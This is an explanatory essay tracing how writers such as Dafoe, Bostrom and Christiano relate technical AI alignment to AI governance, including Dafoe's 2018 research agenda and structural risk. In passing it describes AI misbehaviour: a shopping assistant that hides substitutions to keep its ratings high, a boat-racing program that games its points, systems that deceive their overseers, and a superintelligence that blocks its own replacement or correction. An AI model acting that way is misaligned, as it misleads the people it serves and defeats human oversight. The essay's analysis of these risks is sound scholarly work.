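# Is technical AI alignment one part of AI governance? The argument from 2018 to 2026

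## What alignment and governance mean, and three ways to relate them

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the field that studies how these could work well. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want from them. Computer scientists do most of the work on alignment, while political scientists, lawyers, economists and officials do most of the work on governance. Between 2018 and 2020 several writers, most of them at or near the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, described governance so broadly that it included alignment, along with the questions of who deploys AI, who misuses it and who shares in the gains. Some alignment researchers rejected this view. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of the two words.

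### The terms

In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe gives "AI governance" a descriptive and a normative sense. Descriptively, it covers the policies, norms, laws and institutions that affect how developers build and deploy AI. Normatively, it expresses the hope that these lead to good decisions, which for Dafoe are effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. His usage isn't limited to governments, so a company's release policy counts, and so does a habit among researchers of withholding dangerous results. He also mentions a looser formulation, close to the one in his 2018 research agenda, in which the field studies "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". This is much broader, since it would include almost anything that helps with the transition.

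Technical AI safety is the engineering and scientific work of making AI systems reliable, controllable and aligned. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues set much of the field's early agenda and focused on accidents, meaning unintended, harmful behaviour caused by poor design. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes that description, among several others, as signs that researchers see preventing harm as the field's purpose.

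Alignment has a broad meaning and a narrow one. The broad one comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, an entry for the online encyclopedia Arbital, defined the subject as the study of how to build very capable AI systems "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He deliberately left "good" open, as a placeholder for an ongoing debate. The word "alignment" draws on the image of pointing a rocket. He disliked the name "control problem" because it suggested to him a rocket already pointing the wrong way, with which its builders must wrestle. He also disliked "AI safety" because it made the matter sound like an optional extra. He argued in the entry that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because staying up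 is part of what they mean by building a bridge.

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a narrower definition. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) says that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this property intent alignment, for instance in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021). The definition concerns only the AI's motives. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or even build an unaligned AI by mistake, and still count as aligned. If it buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, it lacks knowledge of that person's tastes. Teaching it about those tastes would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

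Christiano concedes that his definition is imprecise. It is unclear how to apply "motive" to a machine. Equating a system's motive with whatever its training rewarded seems wrong to him, just as it would be a mistake to conclude that humans are out to reproduce as much as possible because evolution optimised them for reproduction. He finds "what H wants" even more problematic. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind paper from the same year (2018), asks how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. It requires the agent both to understand those intentions and to achieve them robustly, so Christiano's apple-buyer would not qualify.

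A household example shows how the terms differ, though all of these authors have far more capable systems in mind. Suppose a family lets an AI system do its grocery shopping.

- It misreads a unit on a new website and orders forty kilos of potatoes. That is a failure of technical safety, in the plain sense of reliability.
- Its makers trained it on customer ratings, and it has learned to keep the ratings high by hiding substitutions from the family. It is not trying to do what they want, so it fails at intent alignment.
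- It tries hard to please them, does not know about the youngest child's nut allergy, and buys the wrong biscuits. Christiano would call this assistant aligned. By Yudkowsky's definition it is not, because running it led to a bad outcome.
- It does exactly what the account holder asks. The account holder is fifteen and is buying knives, and no law or company rule makes anyone check his age. That is a failure of governance.

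Read literally, the knife order is a failure of alignment in the broad sense as well.

### Part, partner or support

One way to relate the two is to treat alignment as part of governance. If governance is about how humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI, then failing to align powerful systems is one of several ways to get through it badly. Dafoe lists four clusters of extreme risk: inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism; great-power war; the problems of control, alignment and political order; and the erosion of values through competition. Alignment is part of the third cluster, and Dafoe compares it with the old political problem of keeping armies, corporations and parties under control, which societies have only partly solved. He expects the two problems to compound each other as AI gives more power to particular groups.

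In the same chapter, however, Dafoe treats research on the safety of highly general AI as a neighbouring field. Its scholars have moved from thought experiments about superintelligence towards experiments on existing systems, and he recommends that governance scholars make a similar shift. So one problem can be part of another even when the people who study it belong to a different discipline. The claim that alignment is "part of governance" is much stronger if it means that governance scholars should set the priorities of alignment research than if it means only that misaligned AI is one of several things that could go wrong.

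Alignment and governance may instead be partners that divide the work. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a clear way to divide it, using the economic idea of a principal–agent problem, which arises whenever one party appoints another to act in its interest. The sponsors of an AI project face such a problem with the scientists they hire. Management and law can deal with it through background checks, auditors and independent monitors, though these slow the project somewhat. The project faces a second principal–agent problem with the machine it is building. Bostrom thinks this one will require new techniques, which only research can provide.

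Even when alignment and governance are treated as partners, their work overlaps. A method for aligning AI does little good if the leading firm finds it too expensive. Researchers can lower the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one, later named the "alignment tax", and institutions can induce firms to pay it.

Governance may instead be a support for alignment. On this view, treaties, company pledges and release rules serve to buy time and keep rivals from racing, so that researchers can finish the technical work before anyone needs it. Yudkowsky's writing leans this way. Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* places alignment within the larger problem of how life that began on Earth can achieve an acceptable share of its potential value. But the other problems he lists there are how to make humans smarter and how to work out what "value" should mean, and he does not include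 laws or institutions. He also requires any alternative to aligned AI to be easier or safer than the easiest useful form of alignment, and its success to open a clear path to victory. By that test, even a treaty that prevents racing is not an alternative unless somebody uses the time it buys.

### How much the definitions settle

These are partly rival claims about the world, but the choice of definitions settles most of the answer. If alignment means intent alignment and governance has its looser formulation, then alignment is one part of governance. A good transition needs systems that do what their operators want, but it also needs other things, since an operator may be a tyrant or a fool. Christiano leaves much outside alignment. He told Filan that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, and that this is a minority of the ways in which humanity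 might fall short of its potential. Among the others, he was most afraid that AI would change how people think and argue about what they want, leading them to settle on values they would not have endorsed beforehand.

Yudkowsky's definition of alignment leaves little of governance outside it. If running the AI produces good outcomes, then nobody has used it to start a ruinous war. The encyclopedia is organized to match, with pages on AI arms races and on the temptation of an AI's owners to declare themselves God-Emperor filed under "AI alignment". The page on the value achievement dilemma is filed there too, even though it describes alignment as the smaller of the two problems.

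Harding and Kirk-Giannini also place governance research within AI safety, but on different grounds. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This definition covers governance proposals with that aim, as well as work on bias, privacy and misinformation, which safety researchers have often treated as marginal.

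Some questions do not depend on how alignment and governance are defined, such as how hard the technical problem is and whether firms would adopt a solution that slowed them down. People who agree on the answers may still disagree about which field contains the other. Agreeing on definitions would not necessarily settle where additional funding should go.

### What hangs on the answer

The labels still have consequences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, drawing on the sociology of academic disciplines, point out that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, whom the public regards as experts and who joins political discussions. These effects grow once journals, departments and funding bodies organise themselves around the boundaries. If alignment is part of governance, a minister who convenes a panel on advanced AI has reason to fill it with people who study institutions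 and to invite machine-learning researchers as one group among several. If governance exists to support alignment, machine-learning researchers decide what they need and lawyers try to obtain it.

Definitions of alignment also affect funding, though less directly than one might expect. In *AI alignment topics*, a call for research proposals, Christiano used a broader definition than his own narrow one, describing alignment as building AI systems "which robustly advance human interests". He then limited the funding to work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general, and to existential risk from irreversible, unintended effects of AI on the course of society. The call excluded short-term problems and the interaction of AI with other technologies that pose an existential risk. A researcher who wanted to study how AI might destabilize nuclear deterrence would probably not have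 qualified, even if the work would advance human interests.

What counts as success also differs between the two fields. An AI that faithfully carries out a dictator's wishes is a success for intent alignment but a disaster by the broad definition. For a governance scholar, the urgent question is how the dictator got it.

### Bostrom's picture and the years before 2018

Before 2018, the most prominent treatment of the whole subject was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that a machine far beyond humans in general intelligence could become extremely powerful, and that an unfriendly one, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so humanity would get only one chance. The book centers on what he called the control problem, "how to control what the superintelligence would do". He sorted the possible answers into methods that limit what the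 machine can do, such as confining it or cutting it off from information, and methods that shape what it wants. Either kind has to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent. The book doesn't turn to strategy for society as a whole until the penultimate chapter.

Much of that strategy is meant to help solve the control problem. Bostrom prefers that superintelligence arrive later partly because delay gives researchers more time to work on the problem, and he noted that most of the best current ideas were at most about a decade old. He worries about races for a similar reason. In his model, several teams compete, and each team's precautions slow it down. If all are equally capable, the team with the fewest precautions wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any. The danger shrinks when differences in capability matter more, when there are fewer teams, or when each team has a stake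 in the others' success. It grows when the teams learn how they stand relative to one another. Bostrom values collaboration largely because it relieves this pressure and lets projects share ideas about control. If nobody solves the control problem, he adds, "it may scarcely matter how much collaboration there is post transition".

Much of the case for governance as a support for alignment rests on the model, which drew objections early. The notes to *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on the book, point out that if precautions brought developers no benefit, nobody would take them even without rivals. Developers gain nothing from winning if the world is ruined, so many models predict too little safety rather than none. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, commented on the notes that safety and capability might reinforce each other, and that customers might reward careful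 firms. To the extent that he is right, alignment needs less protection from competition than Bostrom's sketch implies.

Part of Bostrom's strategy serves aims other than control. His "common good principle" holds that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. As one application, he suggested that firms pledge to share any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, with everyone. His moral argument is that everyone should share the gain because everyone bears the risk. This argument applies in full only if the control problem is solved.

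Bostrom saw the control problem as the centre of the danger, but his closing recommendations put strategic analysis and building a capable, well-informed base of supporters first. He chose these two broad objectives because more of either seemed good in almost any scenario and a small extra effort could go a long way. Technical safety work came afterwards, among more specific measures, with the warning that some of it would also help people build powerful AI sooner.

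Bostrom gave little detail about strategy. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a 2015 review, Brundage admired the analysis of how to design safe systems and found the strategic chapters lucid but "fairly abstract". For example, Bostrom recommended that rival companies invest in one another but did not explain how to get them to do so in a competitive market.

The vocabulary was changing at the same time. Christiano first followed Bostrom in speaking of the control problem, but changed his usage after some people objected to the name. He noted that the meaning also differed slightly, since locking an AI in a very secure box is an answer to the control problem but not part of alignment, which tries to avoid any divergence between the machine's preferences and its operator's. As the technical problem was defined more narrowly, more fell outside it, and it became easier to see it as one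 part of a larger problem.

Bostrom soon turned to policy himself, with two colleagues from Oxford's governance programme. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016, revised up to 2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask what a good approach to policy would look like if superintelligence were on its way. They group their answers under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Avoiding destruction by AI is one entry under efficiency, alongside seizing the technological opportunity, preventing catastrophic failures of global coordination and reducing turbulence. The technical problem at the centre of Bostrom's book enters under avoiding destruction by AI, where policies are judged by how much good effort they would direct to AI safety.

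## 2018: the AI governance research agenda and where it put technical safety

Dafoe set out the broad view of governance in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. He wrote a first draft in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. Its 53 pages are largely questions for other people to answer. He addressed it to scholars, officials and donors who care most about extreme outcomes, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Parts of the agenda support the claim that alignment is one problem within governance, though others contradict it, at least on a literal reading.

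### The problem and the scenario

Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as working out which norms, policies and institutions the world needs so that people build and use advanced AI, meaning AI much more capable than the systems of 2018, in ways that do good. The goal is broad, and a misaligned system would defeat it just as a war would. The means are narrower, because a new training method is not a norm, a policy or an institution. Alignment is therefore part of governance if we go by the goal, but not if we go by the means.

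Dafoe motivates the work with a scenario in which, a year in the future, a leading AI lab comes to believe that a big push could bring superhuman capabilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. These areas might include lie detection, cyber-operations, persuasion, the mapping and manipulation of social networks, and perhaps AI research itself. The lab knows breakthroughs are likely but not which will come first, how they will work, or whether several modest ones might combine into something transformative. He then asks how anyone could build such systems safely, how hard that would be, and which deployment plans and forms of governance would be most likely to benefit the world.

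He defines the governance problem a second time here, more broadly, as preparing for this scenario and for all the other high-stakes implications of advanced AI. A lab that does not know how to build its system safely is unprepared, so this definition includes the technical question.

Dafoe called the scenario urgent "though not implausible". In a survey of machine-learning researchers that he had helped run, the median respondent gave about a 10 per cent chance that AI would outdo humans at every task within a decade, and about 25 per cent within two decades. He warned that the respondents were not expert forecasters. Even so, the length of the interval matters to his case, because nobody could set up an international agency or develop a science of alignment from nothing in 6 to 24 months.

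### A city and its steel

Dafoe divides the field into three research clusters. The "technical landscape" concerns what AI might be able to do, when, and what it would take to make it safe. "AI politics" concerns how firms, governments, publics and researchers will pursue their interests, and how their rivalry might harm all of them. "AI ideal governance" concerns what these groups would build if they cooperated.

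He compares the three to the work of building a new city. Somebody has to study the technical inputs and constraints, such as trends in the price and strength of steel. Somebody has to understand what developers, residents and businesses each want, and how to keep them from ruining things for one another. Somebody has to draw up master plans for the infrastructure, laws and norms of the best city they could agree on.

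AI safety is the last of the three topics in the technical landscape, so in the comparison with town planning it is part of the steel. Planners need to know how strong steel is and what it costs, but they don't need to make it. Metallurgy is not a branch of town planning, even though towns depend on good steel. The comparison therefore supports treating technical safety and governance as separate fields that divide the work, rather than treating one as part of the other. But planners mostly take steel as they find it, whereas the institutions around AI help determine how much safety research happens and whether anyone uses the results, which weakens the comparison. Dafoe allows for this by asking, within the technical cluster, which institutional arrangements best promote safety.

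### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI:

- Robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and pervasive sensors could shift power from the public to leaders and make it hard to win back.
- Great-power war. AI could give one side a large advantage from striking first, or make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage.
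- Misalignment. People could build broadly superhuman systems that are not fully aligned with human values, with human extinction or some other permanent loss as the result.
- Value erosion. Even if humanity escapes the other three, competition could force everyone to keep giving up what they ultimately care about in order to hold on to wealth and power.

Misalignment is one of the four dangers Dafoe lists. He attaches no probabilities to them, and in the preface he declines to advise on which work deserves priority. He does connect misalignment to politics, writing that the risk is probably much greater if labs and countries are racing, because safety measures are likely to take time and resources.

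He treats all four risks as negative externalities, meaning harms to people other than those who cause them. Institutions are the usual remedy for externalities, and he argues that building the right ones, including norms and political arrangements, is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with these risks adequately. Without them, he writes, perhaps "nothing short of a technical miracle" would be enough.

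If that is right, alignment is a governance problem, since good governance would take care of it. But while nobody knows how to align a superhuman system, institutions could suffice only by keeping such a system unbuilt or confined until somebody finds out. Dafoe contemplates institutions that strong. He writes that, to provide safety from non-aligned AI, the world may need centralised control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects together with a ready ability to shut them down. In discussing races, he also raises the worry that great caution before deployment may itself be nearly necessary and sufficient for safety and alignment. But caution only gives researchers time, which they still have to use well. The claim of sufficiency therefore holds only if the "right" institutions include ones that can wait as long as it takes for a technical solution, which comes close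 to making it true by definition.

The claim that governance is necessary is weaker for misalignment than for the other risks on the list. No engineering result alone would stop a ruler from using AI to watch everyone, or a great power from launching a preventive war. But if alignment turned out to be cheap, and firms needed it to sell working products, they might solve it without any new institution. Dafoe's survey of opinions on the difficulty of safety is consistent with that possibility.

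### The safety production function

In his section on safety, Dafoe distinguishes accidents that happen because an AI system is "too dumb" from those that happen because it is "too clever". The "flash crash" of 2010 was an accident of the first kind. Trading algorithms made 20,000 erroneous trades and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off American markets, until automatic safety mechanisms stopped them. His examples of the second kind include a program that was supposed to race a boat but instead drove in circles to collect points. As systems improve, he expects fewer accidents of the first kind and more of the second. The systems may also learn to model and deceive the people who oversee them.

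For governance, he most wants to know what it would take to prevent such failures. He borrows the idea of a production function from economics, where it relates inputs such as labour and machinery to output. A "safety production function" would relate inputs to the safety they produce. Possible inputs include money, computing power, talent and time for evaluation, along with limits on a system's speed, generality or ability to act. Norms and institutions that encourage people to report risks are also on his list. He asks other researchers to estimate the function rather than estimating it himself.

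How radical institutions must be depends on this function and on the rewards for performance. If safety requires giving up little performance, and small differences in performance bring little extra money or power, the problem is probably manageable without "radical institutional innovation". If either condition fails, governance becomes much harder and may call for more extreme measures.

A hypothetical example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose precautions make a system 5 per cent worse. If each 1 per cent of lost performance costs the firm 1 per cent of its revenue, the firm loses about 5 per cent, and a moderate fine for skipping the precautions would be enough to make it take them. If customers strongly prefer the best system, so that each 1 per cent costs 10 per cent of revenue, the same precautions could cost the firm about half its revenue. The fine would then have to be far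 larger, and rivals in other countries would need to face it too.

Dafoe groups opinions about how difficult safety is by its cost relative to the cost of developing the system. He does not assign institutions to each cost range, so the last column below is inferred from his general rule.

| View | Cost of safety, relative to development | What it suggests about institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–10% | Ordinary law and commercial prudence may be enough |
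| Medium | 10–100% | Anything from very little to strong outside control, depending on developers' incentives |
| Hard or near impossible | More than 100%, perhaps much more | Probably institutions able to hold back every serious developer for a long time |
| Unknown | No estimate | Institutions that can adapt as evidence comes in |

For a system that costs $1 billion to develop, "easy" means spending another $10 million to $100 million on safety. "Medium" means up to another $1 billion, and "hard" means more than that. Dafoe illustrates the hard view with Yudkowsky's comparison to engineers who must build a rocket and spacecraft for a moon landing without any test launches.

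The medium band is the most interesting, because Dafoe splits it into four views that agree on the cost and disagree about people:

- Incentives are already right. Companies don't want their bridges to fall down or their nuclear plants to melt.
- Incentives will become right after a few accidents bring lawsuits, consumer pressure or regulation. In a footnote he points out that this assumes recoverable accidents will come before unrecoverable ones.
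- Incentives will never be quite right, but humanity will muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons and nuclear energy.
- Profit, power, overconfidence and rationalisation will work strongly against safety, and people will not be patient enough to get it right.

He thinks the last view is most likely to be true if reckless development gives no warning through survivable accidents, and if moderate effort improves safety steeply. The problem might then be quite tractable for a lab that could spend two years working on it with the finished system, and almost impossible for a lab that could not. On the first view, a lab that could spend the two years needs no outside help, while on the last view somebody has to make it leave a very valuable system unused for that long while its competitors work. Both views assume the same technical difficulty here, so they disagree about institutions and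 motives. When the technical problem is very easy or very hard, technical facts settle more of the disagreement.

Dafoe describes four models of the institution that might be needed to end an international race, from weakest to strongest. The first is an agency that sets safety standards, which he considers feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second would also verify compliance and authorise sanctions, and the third could enforce the rules itself. The fourth would control the dangerous materials and hold a monopoly on the technology, like the Atomic Development Authority that American planners proposed after the Second World War. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview published that May, he said that the world "almost had strong global governance" of a powerful technology after the war. He largely blamed Stalin and the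 Soviet Union for the proposal's failure, and did not think it was a clean test of whether such control could work.

Dafoe gave an earlier version of the safety production function in *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for a 2017 workshop on machine learning and computer security. He gave a range for the extra cost of safety, from 10 to 1,000 per cent, and added four other dimensions. The first two are whether the risks stay with the developer or spill over to everyone else, and whether safety work can proceed alongside development or has to happen at the start or the end. The other two are whether a developer can demonstrate that a system is safe, and whether the people involved agree on what "safe" means.

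Whether safety work can be done in parallel, and whether outsiders can verify the result, can matter as much as the cost. If safety doubles the cost of a project but a second team can do the work in parallel, the lab needs more money but keeps its lead. If the work has to wait until the system exists, the lab may lose the race whatever it spends. And if no outsider can tell a safe system from a dangerous one, inspectors could not enforce even a treaty that every government wanted. In 2018 Dafoe left most of these points as open questions. He asked, for example, whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities. If they could, non-experts could judge the objectives politically, and inspectors could check them without learning as many technical secrets.

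The bands classify opinions, and Dafoe offers no evidence for choosing one over another. They also fit his own rule poorly. The rule depends on how much performance a developer gives up, and a precaution that costs very little to develop might still make the finished system slower or less capable for as long as people use it.

### Containment or division of labour

The case for treating AI safety as part of AI governance rests on the agenda's second definition, its list of four risks and its table of contents, which puts a section on AI safety inside a cluster of AI governance. Dafoe's direct comparison of the two fields counts against this. He writes that AI governance is "often paired with AI safety" and that both aim at beneficial AI. Safety deals with the technical questions of how people build AI, and governance with the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. Governance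 tries to give those people the goals, incentives, time, training and resources they need to act for the benefit of humanity. On this account, governance covers a safety researcher's working conditions but not the content of the research.

Dafoe goes further in footnote 56, saying that safety and governance "can be used as exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" for all the work that beneficial AI requires. Used this way, neither category can contain the other. He adds that the agenda summarises only the aspects of safety that are especially relevant to governance, which explains the section in the table of contents.

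The list and the footnote mostly don't conflict, because the list classifies risks while the footnote classifies kinds of work. Reducing cancer deaths is one of a health ministry's problems, but cell biology is not a branch of public administration. Similarly, the risk of misalignment can be part of the governance problem, because institutions can raise or lower it, even though research on how to train an aligned system belongs to another field. The agenda therefore supports the claim that misalignment risk is part of the governance problem, but not the claim that alignment research is a subfield of governance research. Dafoe nowhere suggests that governance scholars should direct alignment research.

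The footnote's division is too neat even as a way of sorting work. Dafoe counts reducing misuse and "emergent" risks among the goals of technical safety, alongside preventing accidents. He also describes a neglected class of "systemic" risks, which can arise from the interaction of many competing agents even if nobody makes a mistake or acts maliciously; he and Remco Zwetsloot soon wrote about similar dangers as structural risks. His examples of governance arrangements also include technical work, namely verifying a system's properties. Software that lets an inspector check a lab's compliance with a treaty is both engineering and governance. Dafoe splits work on values too, placing the formalising of ethical principles under safety and the question of what humanity's common values are under ideal governance.

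The people he thanks for comments, conversations and related work include Dario Amodei, Jan Leike, Nate Soares and Yudkowsky, all of whom worked on the technical side. He was not writing in isolation from them, though his thanks do not mean that they endorsed his scheme. He kept to the division later in his career. After moving to Google DeepMind, he told 80,000 Hours that his team had separate functions for frontier safety, governance and planning, and that it partnered with a technical safety team.

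### The interview and the slides

In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe mostly treats AI safety as a neighbouring field that started earlier, rather than as part of AI governance. He does mention "how difficult safety is" as one of the questions in the technical landscape. He recalls several people at a conference at Asilomar in California remarking that "AI strategy", an older name for AI governance, was where AI safety had been two years before. He thinks AI researchers saw the safety problem sooner because they were closer to the technology than social scientists and officials.

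When Wiblin asked how he would answer sceptics about superintelligence, Dafoe described four extreme dangers that he thought AI that already existed could cause, even if scientific progress stopped: mass unemployment and inequality, a global oligopoly that pushes countries towards economic nationalism, surveillance and robotic repression, and the loss of secure nuclear deterrents. None of these is misalignment, so his case for governance research does not depend on alignment being hard or on superintelligence arriving.

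The interview also shows that the terms were not yet settled. In it, Dafoe uses "AI governance" both for the whole field and, as in the 2017 slides, for the third cluster alone. In the narrower sense, governance did not include safety, which was in a different cluster. By August 2018 he had renamed the third cluster "AI ideal governance", so that "AI governance" meant all three clusters, including safety. He seems to have been clarifying his terms, since nothing he wrote suggests that he had changed his mind about who should do alignment research.

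Dafoe came closest to listing alignment as a political problem in January 2019, in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, the slides for his talk at a conference on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico. They sorted the political challenges from AI into four groups. One, "Politics of Algorithms", had nine entries, including privacy, fairness, accountability, safety and alignment. But the slide's heading limits it to near-term AI, so alignment appears there alongside problems such as biased or opaque algorithms rather than human extinction. Another slide lists AI safety under the technical landscape, as before. Dafoe may have meant that somebody must decide whose goals a deployed system serves, which is a political matter even when the engineering works. The list alone doesn't settle what he meant, and it is weak evidence that he considered alignment part of AI governance.

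### 2022: the old problem of control

Dafoe's chapter in the Oxford handbook relates the two problems in another way. An early version of the idea was in the 2018 agenda, where he compared AI alignment with arranging laws so that firms produce social value by pursuing profit. This often fails, as it did with Enron's accounting, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He pointed out that those firms employed many people with common sense, and that their regulators were about as intelligent as the people they regulated. Powerful AI systems, by contrast, might lack common sense and be far more intelligent than whoever governs them.

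In the 2022 chapter, Dafoe generalises the comparison by placing AI in a broad class of "intelligence technologies", which improve the ability to solve cognitive tasks. The class includes abacuses, dictionaries, bureaucracies, markets and military general staffs. Simple tools can bias their users, and the more general and autonomous technologies can work against the people they are supposed to serve. Markets do so when trade harms third parties. Officials and generals do so too, and Dafoe cites President Kennedy's struggles with the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

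Dafoe analyses all of this as a principal–agent problem, an idea that Bostrom had applied to AI projects in 2014. An agent normally knows things that the principal doesn't. An advanced AI system might also be so much more intelligent that the principal would not know what questions to ask or where to look. Social scientists have long studied remedies such as oversight, transparency, protection for whistleblowers and representation. Yet AI researchers do almost all of the work on aligning AI, and Dafoe argues that they would benefit from the help of experts in social science and governance. Bullock, Chen and colleagues, who edited *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, seem to have agreed that the subject concerns their field, since they placed "Aligned with Whom?", a chapter co-written by the economist Anton Korinek, near the front of the volume.

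Dafoe's 2022 chapter is more cautious about institutions than the 2018 agenda. In the abstract, he says that strong global institutions "ultimately may be required" to avoid the greatest dangers of competition between great powers, but he doesn't repeat the agenda's suggestion that the right institutions would be nearly enough to deal with every extreme risk, including misalignment. He also describes alignment more narrowly. In 2018 the danger was AI not fully aligned with human values, whereas in 2022 the alignment problem is to build agents that adopt the intentions of their human principal, which is close to Christiano's intent alignment.

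An analogy between two problems does not make one part of the other. If controlling AI resembles controlling an army, specialists in each can learn from the other, but the problems remain distinct. It is also uncertain how much older remedies such as audits and whistleblowing will help with AI. Auditors can usually follow what a company did once they have its books, and whistleblowing depends on a person inside the organisation who has a conscience. These conditions may not hold for an AI system more intelligent than its overseers, which is a reason to think, as Bostrom does, that controlling it will require new techniques.

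## 2019: accidents, misuse and structural risk

In February 2019 Dafoe returned to the "systemic" risks of his 2018 agenda in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for Lawfare, an American website on law and national security. He wrote it with Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that analysts had been dividing the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, and that this division hid another kind of cause. Their argument covers both harms unrelated to faulty engineering and faulty engineering itself, where it goes further than the agenda did in treating technical safety as dependent on politics.

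### The last step in a causal chain

In the article, misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm. Examples include fake videos made for political disruption and small drones turned into flying bombs. Accident risk is the possibility that AI systems cause harm by behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings. The article doesn't mention alignment, but a misaligned system does things its makers did not intend, so by these definitions misalignment is a kind of accident risk.

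Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that analyses of accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm, meaning the system that went wrong or the person who misused the technology. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The causal chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

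Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the structural view of risk from the misuse and accident views by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. Analysts of misuse and of accidents both assume that the change would greatly reduce the chance of harm. Analysts who take the structural view assume that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. Suppose ten labs are racing to release similar systems, and one decides to spend six more months on testing. If the other nine carry on, the public still gets a poorly tested system at almost the same date. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

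The views also lead to different remedies and different experts.

| | Misuse | Accident | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the analyst would change | A malicious person's motives, incentives or access | An engineer's patience, competence or caution | The incentives and circumstances that everyone faces |
| Typical remedies | Review before publication, limits on access | Systems that people can interpret and that cope with new conditions | Shared norms and institutions |
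| Whom to consult | Specialists in other technologies with military and civilian uses, such as biotechnology | Machine-learning scientists and engineers | Social scientists and historians |

### How AI could change the situation people are in

One half of the structural view concerns how a technology changes the choices people face. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with Europe's railways before 1914. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but the armies' train schedules interlocked, so governments had to order mobilisation quickly and completely or not at all. On a prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty.

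Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that scholars dispute this interpretation, which the historian A. J. P. Taylor called "war by timetable". In the scholarly forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military schedules overwhelmed diplomacy that would otherwise have succeeded. The continental powers had given remarkably little thought to the terms of a settlement, and it was the danger of war that pressed them to bargain. Dale Copeland thinks Germany preferred a continental war to a local one because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. If Copeland is right, a change in one government's aims would have removed much of the danger, and 1914 is a poor example of structural risk. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, historians have swung for a century between long-term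 causes and the decisions of the final weeks, and no consensus has lasted. The railway example illustrates a mechanism but is weak evidence of how often it operates.

The main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. AI, together with other new technologies, might help a state track its rival's missiles, submarines and command systems closely enough to destroy them. A rival that feared this would have reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have raised the risk of war even if no AI system were used in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that it "remains to be seen how plausible this scenario really is". They expect similar pressure in cyber-operations if AI favours attackers over defenders, and they mention monopoly, lost jobs and lost privacy as possible economic and social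 effects.

These harms could occur even if every system did exactly what its operator wanted, so better alignment would not prevent them. They resemble the value erosion that Dafoe had listed and what later writers called gradual disempowerment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), a survey of 272 experts, supports the point for some economic harms. The experts blamed the persistence of certain risks on economies of scale in computing and on feedback between commercial and political power. The study concludes that safeguards built into a model cannot resolve these dynamics, and assigns them to competition policy, labour protections and governance. These findings rest on expert judgement, and observed cases are still scarce in at least one area. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an analysis of 177,000 tools that let AI agents act on other software, describes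 the structural risks of such agents as "mostly theoretical".

### The Uber crash

The structural view also covers the reverse effect, that of incentives on the safety of the technology. The main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the braking off. Commentators had at first blamed the car's "brittle" vision system. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, the engineers feared that an overly sensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. More and better engineers might have helped, they write, but technical changes are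 not enough unless the pressures change too. They conclude that safety is "not just a technical challenge but also a political one".

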